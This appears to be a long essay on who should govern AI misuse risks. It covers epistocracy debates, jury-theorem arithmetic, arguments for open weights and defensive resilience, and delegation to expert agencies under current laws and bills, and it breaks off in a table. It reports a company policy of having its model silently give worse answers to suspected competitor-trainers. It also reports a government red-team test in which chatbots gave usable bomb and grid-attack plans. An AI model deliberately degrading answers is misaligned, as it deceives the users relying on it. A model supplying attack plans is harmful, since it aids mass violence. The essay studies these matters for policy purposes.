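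Few people have ever consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund requires a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. Someone who objects because they want their own race to rule has a disqualified view, and so does someone who is crazy. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified. An atheist may be wrong about God and still be entitled to a justification that doesn't depend on Catholic doctrine. Estlund thinks claims that one group of citizens is wiser than the rest will nearly always face a reasonable objection from some qualified point of view.

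Estlund develops one such objection in detail against Mill. Education improves judgement, other things being equal, but the educated may also share some trait that makes their judgement worse. Graduates might come disproportionately from one class or race, for example. A government could correct for this by giving the extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matched the population in race, class and gender, and it could add religion if a critic raised it. But the critic might also suspect that racism is more common among graduates than in the population at large, which no practical test would reveal. Or there might be a distorting trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund suggests, half in jest, that the highly educated might be more sexually frustrated and govern like puritans. His objection requires only that a reasonable person, knowing the history of privileged electorates, could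 suspect such a bias, even if nobody has shown that it exists.

One could easily suspect the same of experts on catastrophe. People who spend their careers studying a danger may have chosen the field because they were already convinced of the danger. Matching them to the population by age, sex and race would not correct for that.

Several philosophers reply that Estlund's argument proves too much. Thomas Mulligan argues that his objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, extends the worry about hidden bias to democracy itself. Caplan had already complained that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund answered that there can be legitimate bosses, and that only "because I know best" fails to justify their authority. Majority rule does differ from expert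 rule in that it doesn't depend on telling any citizen that their neighbour is wiser. But Estlund also holds that democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, in a way that all qualified views can accept. A reasonable person might doubt this about an electorate voting on virus research. So his critics have a point about hidden bias, but they don't answer his question of why knowing best would entitle someone to rule.

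Brennan's anti-authority tenet is the other main reply, and it works less well for dangerous technology than for elections. Barring the worst-informed tenth of voters would still leave most of the country voting. But if the test is whether someone can tell a harmless stretch of DNA from a toxin gene, nearly everyone fails, including most legislators, and only specialists are left to take charge. The argument then gives experts power because they know more, which Brennan said it avoided.

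Another problem is finding the experts. Raz's argument for authority depends on people doing better by obeying, but Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, objects that they gain nothing if recognising an expert is as hard as judging the issue. Those who can recognise experts will often have reason to follow different ones, so no expert acquires authority over everybody. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, goes further and argues that there is no way to identify the politically competent. Both worries are much stronger for general political wisdom than for laboratory skill, since a biologist who claims to recognise toxin genes can take a blind test.

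### Crowds, diversity and shared errors

So far the critics have mostly granted that experts would make better decisions. Others deny it, and they usually begin with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose n voters, with n odd, choose between two options of which one is correct. Each voter independently picks the correct option with probability p. The chance that the majority is correct is then

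P = Σ C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

If each of them is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd would do even worse. The theorem also requires more voters than people tend to assume. Estlund, who doubts that it applies to politics, writes that 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would almost certainly get the right answer. The formula gives about 73%, and it takes some 10,000 such voters to reach 98%.

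The theorem also does not favour a larger group simply because it is larger. If eleven independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. Matching that takes around 200 independent citizens who are each right 55% of the time.

The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem than any of this. Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their errors can still be linked. Voters read the same reports, use the same concepts and may sit in the same overheated room, so when one of them goes wrong, the others probably will too. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that when everyone relies on one body of evidence, the group's accuracy approaches but never exceeds the probability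 that the evidence isn't misleading, however large the group grows. They think many expert panels are arguably in this situation.

Suppose, for example, that the shared evidence points to the correct answer 75% of the time. Each citizen reads the evidence correctly 60% of the time and each expert 90% of the time, and they all vote according to their reading. Overall, a citizen is then right 55% of the time and an expert 70% of the time, as before.

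| Group | Each member is right | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if everyone shares the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 citizens | 55% | 84% | 74% |
| 10,001 citizens | 55% | almost 100% | 75% |
| 11 experts | 70% | 92% | 75% |

When everyone relies on the same evidence, the three groups do almost equally well, and adding members to any of them barely helps. A second, independent source of evidence would help more than another ten thousand voters or another ten professors. This is a problem both for people who trust crowds and for people who treat expert consensus as strong confirmation, since the experts may all have read the same few studies.

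A prominent individual can do similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, consider groups in which each voter has some chance of simply following an opinion leader. Such a group approaches infallibility as it grows only if that chance is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter who doesn't follow the leader is right. The limit is about 9% when p is 55%, and about 29% when p is 70%. So a field with one revered figure could lose most of the benefit of having many members.

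Dietrich and Spiekermann still think larger groups are generally more reliable, though never infallible, as long as people are right more often than wrong across the whole range of problems they face. Estlund doubts even this condition, since a society with a systematic prejudice could easily do worse than a coin flip. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that persistent error is unstable, because people who discover that they are usually wrong can start doing the opposite. But they need feedback to discover this, and nobody, expert or layperson, has had any on AI-assisted attacks that kill millions, because none has happened.

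In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) gives a different reason to trust the many. She argues that the quality of democratic decisions depends more on how differently the participants think than on how able each one is. She builds on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random selection of problem-solvers can outperform a team of the individually best ones because the best tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same place.

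Suppose there are 100 ways to get a dangerous order past a DNA company's checks. Five virologists with similar training find the same 80. A customs officer finds only 30, but 15 of those are among the 20 that the virologists missed. Adding the officer raises the total to 95, while adding a sixth virologist might not raise it at all.

Landemore goes further and argues that the easiest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone, since nobody knows in advance which perspectives a political problem will require. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a hostile examination of the mathematics, fairly objects that the theorems presuppose participants with a certain level of ability, so ability remains crucial. The customs officer improved the team by knowing about customs, and adding a thousand people who knew nothing about DNA orders, shipping or fraud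 would not have helped the team find anything more.

Even if the diversity argument succeeds, it supports a wide search for ideas and objections, which doesn't require a vote. An expert agency could publish its draft rules, pay outsiders to find flaws in them and still make the final decision itself. Landemore's best point against a panel of virologists therefore concerns who should sit on the panel and who may criticise it. She gives less reason to think that a referendum would do better.

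### Rule by a machine that knows best

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI epistocracy. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by a machine whose decisions are more likely to be right than those of any person or group of people.

Several of these objections would fail against a machine that met the definition. If it decides better than every human group, it decides better than Condorcet's crowd and Landemore's diverse assembly. It may have biases, but by assumption they don't make its decisions worse than ours. If correct decisions include morally correct ones, Dahl's complaint that technical experts lack moral insight no longer applies. But the definition assumes away the hard part, which is how citizens would find out that a particular system met it. Estlund's question also seems to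 be as strong an objection to rule by a machine as to rule by a professor, at least while reasonable people doubt that the machine knows best.

Donahue still thinks epistocracy is flawed. His "Collective Moral Achievement Objection" is that no form of it gives a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. The objection is attractive because a country that argues for decades about slavery and finally abolishes it has done something its citizens can regard as theirs. If a perfectly wise ruler had abolished slavery on the first day, the slaves would have been free much sooner, which matters far more, but abolition would not have been the country's own achievement.

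Dahl had a related idea, that a people learns to act responsibly by governing itself and making mistakes. Both ideas are weaker as objections to an authority over a single danger. A people that lets specialists decide which DNA orders to block still makes its own decisions, good and bad, about courts, schools, wars and the welfare state. It also can't learn from a mistake that causes its extinction, or add to its record afterward. But if the specialists also decided how much liberty to sacrifice for safety, they would be taking over one of the larger moral choices a society faces, and Donahue's objection would apply again.

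### One danger and a revocable mandate

Narrowing the experts' mandate also weakens Dahl's case against them. Dahl distinguishes delegated power, which officials can abuse but the people can take back, from power that the people give away for good. Guardians would hold the second kind, so citizens could recover it only by revolution. He adds that authoritarian regimes have never found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians, or to remove those who prove unfit. These objections count against a permanent council of experts, but rather little against an agency that a legislature can abolish.

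Dahl argues that prudent people should choose the system whose worst outcome is least bad, and that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune while an imperfect autocracy is an abomination. An advocate of guardianship could turn this argument against him, because if democracy might let everyone die, the rule seems to favour the guardians. But guardians could also let everyone die, through error or a failed cover-up, and they could establish a tyranny that nobody could end. Giving guardians permanent power would make sense only if it prevented more catastrophes than a mandate that voters could withdraw. That is possible, since a frightened or careless legislature might abolish the agency just before it was needed, but the argument from knowledge does not show that permanent power is likely to prevent more catastrophes.

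Estlund's theory leaves more room for a narrow authority than his slogan suggests. He is inclined to accept that judges and appointed officials have more power than other citizens. He also holds that an authority can bind people if it would have been wrong of them to refuse it. For example, if there were no courts and somebody proposed a decent jury system, nobody could rightly refuse, so the system has authority without anyone's actual consent. Screening DNA orders might pass the same test if it greatly reduced a real chance of mass death while burdening honest customers little. This argument goes beyond what Estlund claims, and it depends on evidence of the danger that reasonable sceptics can examine, so a regulator who keeps all the evidence secret couldn't use it.

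According to Brennan, Estlund even agrees that handing the right issues to the right experts would produce better decisions, but doesn't believe that anyone can both know and publicly justify which experts to trust with which issues. This looks possible for narrow enough issues. Reasonable people can agree on who is able to recognise a toxin gene, because they can check. They can't agree on who knows how much risk a civilisation should run, or on who can foresee the next attack. Similarly, outsiders can expose hidden bias in work they can test, but it may persist for decades in forecasts of events that have never happened.

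Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, thinks Estlund's argument fails to block every form of epistocracy, but he offers a modest argument against giving experts more authority. The options available may depend on who is choosing, so people who choose imperfectly from a good set of options could do better than experts who choose perfectly from a poor one. This argument applies well to dispersed misuse. Suppose experts devise a rule that would stop 99% of dangerous orders if every laboratory obeyed it, but the laboratories that handle half of the orders resent the experts and ignore it. The rule would then stop about 50%. A cruder rule from an elected legislature would protect people better if every laboratory followed it and it stopped 80%.

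Cooperation of this kind depends on public confidence. Williams (2022) argues in *The Problem of Political Credibility* that an authority is stable only if citizens can become reasonably confident that it is legitimate, and that they can more easily see whether a government avoids harm than whether it promotes justice. In misuse prevention, even avoided harm is hard to see, but outsiders could give citizens better grounds for confidence by regularly sending the agency disguised dangerous orders and publishing how many it caught.

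## The case for spreading capability and defence widely

An agency that only screens DNA orders can win public confidence partly because it has so little power. Jeremy Howard doubts that an agency licensing AI models could stay that limited. In a 2023 essay that began as a critical review of the proposals by Anderljung and colleagues, he concluded that restricting powerful models could be more dangerous than sharing them. Other opponents of central control worry less than Howard about tyranny and put more weight on how defenders could use the same tools.

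### Howard's argument against licences

Howard reasons roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen. Nobody can make one that does everything useful and nothing harmful.
2. To prevent misuse, a regulator therefore has to keep most people away from the full model and let them use only a narrow service built on it.
3. Insiders' advantage over customers grows, because they can use the full model to build the next one faster.
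4. Anyone who wants money or power will then try to get the full model. A thief or a bribed employee can copy its weights, and a rich organisation can train a model of its own.
5. The board that decides who may build such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", which makes it a prize for industry to capture.

Howard fears a monopoly but also predicts that copies will leak, and reconciles the two by arguing that the leaks would be selective. Criminals, governments and large companies would get the full model, while law-abiding people would have only the restricted service. This is plausible as long as the thieves keep their copies to themselves. Once a copy reaches a public website, as LLaMA did, anyone can get it and the monopoly ends.

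Howard considers two futures, and licensing looks bad in both. If AI progress stalls, licences are an unnecessary nuisance that gives some companies a protected market. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, whoever holds the licences could dominate everyone else. But dispersed misuse is mainly a risk in a future between these two, where a model can help a few people make a plague but is far from making its owner stronger than a state. In that future, licensing might prevent something terrible, and the gap in power between licence holders and everyone else would be tolerable.

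Howard would regulate the use of AI models instead of licensing their development. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first. People who did harm with a model would be liable, but its maker usually would not be, unless it had been negligent or had clearly contributed to the harm. Howard argues that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. These rules suit a bank or a hospital, which can be located, can pay damages and has something to lose. They won't deter an attacker who expects to die, and no defendant could pay adequate damages for an attack that killed a million people.

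He also makes a positive case for openness, modelled on the Enlightenment. Elites once kept education and the vote to themselves because they thought ordinary people too wicked to be free, and they were wrong. He argues that most people would use powerful AI to create and protect, and that a whole society of experts would spot threats that a handful of employees would miss. But the argument for central control doesn't assume that ordinary people are wicked, since Bostrom's figure of one in a million implies that nearly everyone is decent.

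### What has happened to its premises

The advantage of insiders is much better documented now than in 2023. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product as saying that early use of the company's Astra model let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months.

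Companies have also been willing to use their position against rivals. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

Howard's claim that any large organisation could train its own model holds up less well today. He put the price at about $100 million, which was about 1.4% of the $7 billion annual revenue of the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest. Konwinski says the full cost of a new frontier model now reaches into the billions, or at least a seventh of that company's revenue. Copying a model is still easy when someone publishes its weights, but the best models may be getting harder to match. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms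 (2026) judges that the companies' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones and that the gap is probably widening. However, danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in calling them harmless.

Howard's premise that "we have time" has held up worst. He relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. By September 2026, OpenAI said that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, and few people would now be 99% confident that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043. The forecast was also about the wrong thing, because a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers without being transformative or general.

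Events have also complicated Howard's prediction of capture. In June 2026 US officials limited Anthropic's latest models to about 100 American companies and agencies, with what the technology analyst Evans (2026) called "no process or transparency". Howard was right that control of access would give a few people great power. But his account would lead us to expect a leading company to use the government, and here the government used that power against one.

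That month Howard made a proposal for people who want to slow AI self-improvement, though he would rather open it up as widely as possible. In a thread that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, he suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He says the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the ban would pass to the rival. Still, the lead would probably change hands more often, which would reduce the imbalance he fears. The company could also provide access through a hosted service, which would let it cut off a customer who asked for help with a pathogen.

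In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks the head of Anthropic to support a stronger rule requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. The rule exempts internal models, so a company could comply by keeping its best model to itself, which would widen the gap between insiders and everyone else.

### Resilience in place of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, recommend similar policies but start from nearly the opposite premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did. They use "non-proliferation" to mean any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, chip export controls or a ban on open-weight models.

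They think a model is a bad place to stop misuse because it lacks context. Suppose a fraudster asks a model to summarise someone's public profile and later to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model can't tell fraud from marketing. If it refused every such request, honest users would lose a useful tool. The better defences are where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and training for staff. But the example suits their case better than some others would. The purpose of a request for help in making a virus more transmissible is much clearer, and a model can refuse it with much less loss to the public.

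They argue that non-proliferation also fails, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and costs keep falling. Malicious developers will ignore licences. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and the controls would have to grow harsher to remain as effective. The controls would also reduce the market to a few suppliers. If thousands of applications run on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only those suppliers' staff would have the deep access that safety research needs.

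They would fund fairly concrete measures. Their follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and for rewards to people who report flaws in products outside the technology industry. For biology, it proposes better screening of DNA orders, records of who obtains dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds to find the gaps. The 2025 essay adds early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical staff in government. They argue that these measures would help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. They admit that this isn't true of promoting open models and competing regulators, which might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

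Screening DNA orders is a control at the source, so on biology Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that something should be restricted. They disagree about whether to restrict models.

Their view of AI has since become more dramatic. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, although in their tests expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. They plot opinions on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the human bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while defenders of the status quo take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues argue for taking both seriously,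 reforming institutions and making resilience, "the most neglected component today", central to defence.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants society to speed up technology in general but give priority to whatever helps people defend themselves more than it helps them do harm. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The magazine Big Think gives examples such as vaccines that local factories can make from open designs, disease monitoring that starts before pathogens become cheap to engineer, and phone chips that stay secure after someone has hacked the rest of the device.

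Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first. Buterin adds that the defences should be hard for any central authority to control. For example, a vaccine that only one government can make gives that government power over everyone who needs it.

Even so, Buterin would add other measures to defence, evidently because he thinks defences might not be ready in time. The cryptocurrency site Coinlive reports that he would make users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm, and would build a global "soft pause" into industrial computing hardware. His liability rule would reach further up the supply chain than Howard's, and the pause would be among the most centralised controls anyone has proposed.

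### Three claims that need different evidence

Opponents of central control often argue that it cannot work, that it is unjust, and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, though people tend to treat them as one.

Perfect control of models probably can't last, but control can delay access by some months, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a delay might be useful. If nobody could restrict a technology that let anyone kill millions, like the easy nukes Bostrom imagines, the world would be in terrible trouble, and wide access would still not be safe. The claim that control will soon fail also fits badly with the fear of monopoly, since a restriction that fails within a year can't keep one company in charge for decades.

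The objection that control is unjust doesn't depend on whether control works. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which is close to Estlund's requirement. They are most suspicious of measures that act before harm occurs, burden people who did nothing wrong, and bypass normal lawmaking. Requiring a driving licence does the first two, and few people think it unjust. So the argument is a reason to demand a high standard of proof and to prefer legislation to decrees, but it doesn't rule out a narrow control that a legislature has debated and can repeal.

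Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between fields. Suppose wide access multiplies the number of capable attackers by *k* and the share of attacks that succeed by *r*. The expected number of successful attacks falls only if *k* × *r* is less than 1. With ten times as many attackers, defenders would have to cut the success rate by more than 90%.

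Software offers an encouraging precedent. For years anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs to expose its flaws. They find flaws on a scale no human can match, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. However, a company can survive many small break-ins and learn from each, whereas one successful release of a sufficiently contagious pathogen might cause a catastrophe. In biology, therefore, even a large fall in *r* may not be reassuring.

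### Slow defences and permanent releases

Narayanan and Kapoor provide much of the best reply to their own position. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools, and they note that attackers don't have to wait. Most defenders are organisations, so the bottlenecks that protect jobs from AI also keep hospitals from fixing their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and they don't expect this transition to be smooth either. Resilience also requires a legislature to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which they concede the US government does badly.

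When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, in April 2026, critics of open weights warned that digital infrastructure would not be ready when an open-weight equivalent appeared. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) replied that people had raised similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Those alarms are a fair reason to ask for evidence, but they are a poor guide to whether the next model will be harmless, because each concerned a much weaker one.

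Some attacks may have no cheap defence. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that restrictions on dangerous materials work against attackers with or without AI. This is a good answer as long as the materials are hard to get. If an attacker does get them, the remaining defences, such as vaccines, masks and better ventilation, are expensive and can take years to put in place.

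Publishing weights is also permanent, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that has been too strict can allow a model's release later, but it can't recall copies once they are out. Howard fears instead that bad regulation may become impossible to undo once somebody profits from it. Leaded petrol did take decades to remove, but a legislature can at least repeal a law.

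Some advocates of openness have therefore looked for ways to spread knowledge without publishing everything. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, accept that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on weights after release. They propose publicly backed institutions whose researchers could study frontier models without working for the companies, and could advise governments that now depend on those companies for expertise. Konwinski wants a similar "research commons" but admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Neither plan would give every hospital its own defences, but both would reduce the companies' control over knowledge without giving dangerous abilities to anonymous users.

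### Giving defenders access first

The most practical compromise is to give defenders a head start. A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a new model gives the people who maintain important systems early access to the model, so they can find and fix vulnerabilities before its wider release. *AI #162* describes how Anthropic initially offered Mythos to people working in cybersecurity, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order providing for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

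How much this helps depends on how quickly each defender can become safe. If a defender needs *d* months and has a head start of *h* months, it stays exposed for *d* − *h* months, or not at all if *h* is larger. The repair times below are illustrative, and the head starts match the Singapore document's low and high estimates of how far open-weight models lag.

| Defender | Months needed | Months exposed with no head start | With 3 months | With 12 months |
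|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 18 | 18 | 15 | 6 |
| Water utility | 60 | 60 | 57 | 48 |

Giving defenders a model shortly before attackers get it fully protects the browser maker but barely helps the water utility. The utility could even be worse off until it installs the repair, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Early access works less well in biology, because it doesn't tell vaccine researchers which pathogen an attacker will choose.

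Head starts also cost AI companies money. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that companies recoup their costs only in the few months when a model is at the frontier, so every week of delay loses them revenue. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the 100 companies a government approves.

Someone must also decide who counts as a defender. *The Electric Monk*, a newsletter from AI for the rest of us, objects to a technology company choosing which banks and governments deserve protection. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the choice less arbitrary. A fixed end date for early access would stop the first users from keeping their advantage permanently, but it would come while the water utilities were still exposed. Waiting until they were protected would take years, and another developer might publish equally capable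 weights long before then.

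## The case for experts with a limited mandate

Someone who decides which banks and hospitals get a new AI model early, or whether the public gets it at all, has a great deal of power. Defenders of a limited mandate would let experts hold this power as long as elected bodies set the aims and can take it back. Democracies already do this with central banks and drug regulators. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such delegation works because a legislature or electorate can monitor the experts, assess their performance and revoke their power. All three are harder when the danger is AI misuse.

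### Jeffrey's limited epistocracy

Jeffrey would give expert institutions the final say, but only within their own fields. This limit largely avoids the problem of finding the experts. An established institution can also act faster in an emergency than politicians who have to consult advisers. Her example is Hurricane Katrina. People blamed the slow response on an inexperienced presidential appointee at the federal emergency agency, and on a governor and a mayor who were slow to declare an emergency.

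Estlund asks what makes the experts boss. Jeffrey replies that a government is legitimate if it interferes with people only for good reasons that are acceptable to every qualified point of view. She argues that experts who don't have to please lobbyists or voters will act on the best evidence, so their orders won't be arbitrary. That doesn't seem to follow, because experts may still have careers and pet theories to protect. If no elected body can dismiss them, the public has no remedy when their reasons turn out to be bad.

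Jeffrey spends longer on the charge of political exclusion. If an institution has both a right to be believed and a right to be obeyed, citizens seem to have no rational way to object to its orders. She compares them to students whose laboratory director forbids an experiment for reasons they can't follow. The students can't show that the director is wrong without running the experiment. During Liberia's 2014 Ebola outbreak, some people refused to follow health rules that conflicted with their religious beliefs and burial customs, and the authorities had no need to listen to their objections.

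She proposes that experts settle the facts but give people a choice of what to do about them. An order would take the form "do A if you hold these values, or B if you hold those", and each person would have to be able to follow at least one option willingly, without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. "Evacuate or pay a fine" fails this test, because some people who want to stay can't afford the fine. A cap on personal carbon emissions, by contrast, would let people decide what to cut and suggest new ways to comply.

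This works less well against deliberate attackers, who look for the weakest option. Suppose DNA companies may either check every customer's identity, which stops 99% of dangerous orders, or scan every sequence, which stops 80%. If half the companies choose each method and attackers pick a company at random, the rule stops about 90%. If attackers seek out the companies that only scan, it stops 80%. Experts could reduce this problem by offering only options that are about equally strong, but a researcher deeply committed to publishing model weights might then find none of them acceptable. Jeffrey's citizens also can't vote out whoever writes their list of options, while citizens under a limited mandate can, at least indirectly.

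### When a legislature may delegate

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when a legislature may hand power to officials it doesn't control from day to day. He argues that expertise alone is a poor reason, since experts can advise in public and leave the decision to ministers. A better reason is to commit to a policy that politicians would otherwise be tempted to abandon. For example, they want low inflation in the long run but are tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so they give control of rates to an independent central bank. Tucker sets several tests for such delegation, and a body that could block a dangerous AI model does well on some and badly on others.

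The legislature must be able to specify the goal. The Bank of England has to aim for 2% inflation, and statisticians publish the rate every month. No legislature has said what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and if one did, nobody could easily check whether an agency had met the target. Suppose the target were at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack using AI, and a careless agency let the true chance rise to one in 50. It would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without an attack, compared with 99% for an agency that met the target. An attack-free record would have to last about 156 years before it was 20 times as likely under the good agency as under the careless one.

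A legislature could instead set a target for something officials can measure. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes a test in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as attackers. In under 12 hours, each of four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for setting off a bomb and for attacking the power grid. A statute could require chatbots to withstand such a test for a stated time against investigators with a stated budget. An attack takes much more than a workable plan, so the test would measure the safeguards more than the danger, but everyone could see when a company or its regulator had missed the target.

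Society's preferences about the goal must also be reasonably stable. Nearly everyone wants to prevent mass murder and will still want to next year, but people's views on how much privacy or medical progress to give up to prevent it are much less settled.

The comparison with central banks is strongest on commitment, the ability to keep to a policy under political pressure. A government that is counting on AI for economic growth, or for an advantage over China, will be tempted to allow the release of a dangerous model. After a scare, it may be equally tempted to ban a harmless one. An agency with some distance from both pressures could apply its rules more consistently.

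Tucker also asks whether the agency's tools will work, and whether outside experts can judge how it uses them. Blocking a model restrains the company that made it, but doesn't stop a rival from publishing similar weights some months later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only as far as the testing agency's staff and tools can keep up. According to Kornbluh, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

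An AI agency would be harder for outsiders to scrutinize than a central bank. Any economist can check a central bank's reasoning against published statistics, but much of the evidence about dangerous models has to stay secret, so a critic would need security clearance from the same government that runs the agency.

The agency must not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. A change in interest rates moves wealth between savers and borrowers, but it applies to everybody at once. An order to block a model applies to one company and may send its customers to a rival. The company should therefore get a hearing and an appeal, which nobody expects from a committee that sets interest rates.

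Finally, the legislature must be capable of oversight, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Senator Adam Schiff, who has proposed one of the main bills, says in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he is "far from an expert" after four years of learning about AI, and he isn't sure that all his colleagues have been learning about it too.

A body that may block any model it considers too dangerous fails the tests on goals and values, but it would come much closer to passing if it could block a model only for failing tests that a legislature has described. Medical device regulation shows that experts can hold such a veto and still answer for how they use it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the FDA's rules for devices that use AI as strong on accountability, because the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a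 database of harmful events and can order recalls. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,250 such devices, but most were narrow systems whose performance reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI.

### Laws and bills

When a legislature delegates power to an agency, Tucker wants the statute to set out the agency's purpose and powers, its procedures, how it will explain its use of discretion, how it reports to the legislature, and what happens when an emergency takes it to the limits of its powers. Few AI laws now in force delegate enough for these rules to matter. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The states can punish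 a company that breaks these laws, but the company still decides whether to release its model.

The laws differ mainly in how much oversight they require. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California may go further, since Kornbluh says an expert report for Governor Gavin Newsom proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest companies and that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down.

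The EU's AI Act gives experts a formal role but leaves the decision to the European Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate, and can ultimately require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but it doesn't have to do either. The panel has no veto, but its alerts are stronger than ordinary advice because officials would find them awkward to ignore.

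Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Had the Act been in force when two American models went offline for 18 days in June 2026, officials would have had to follow this procedure if they were acting on such a risk.

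| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the aims | Who decides on a release | Appeal | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State legislature | The developer | No release decision to appeal; courts hear penalty cases | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
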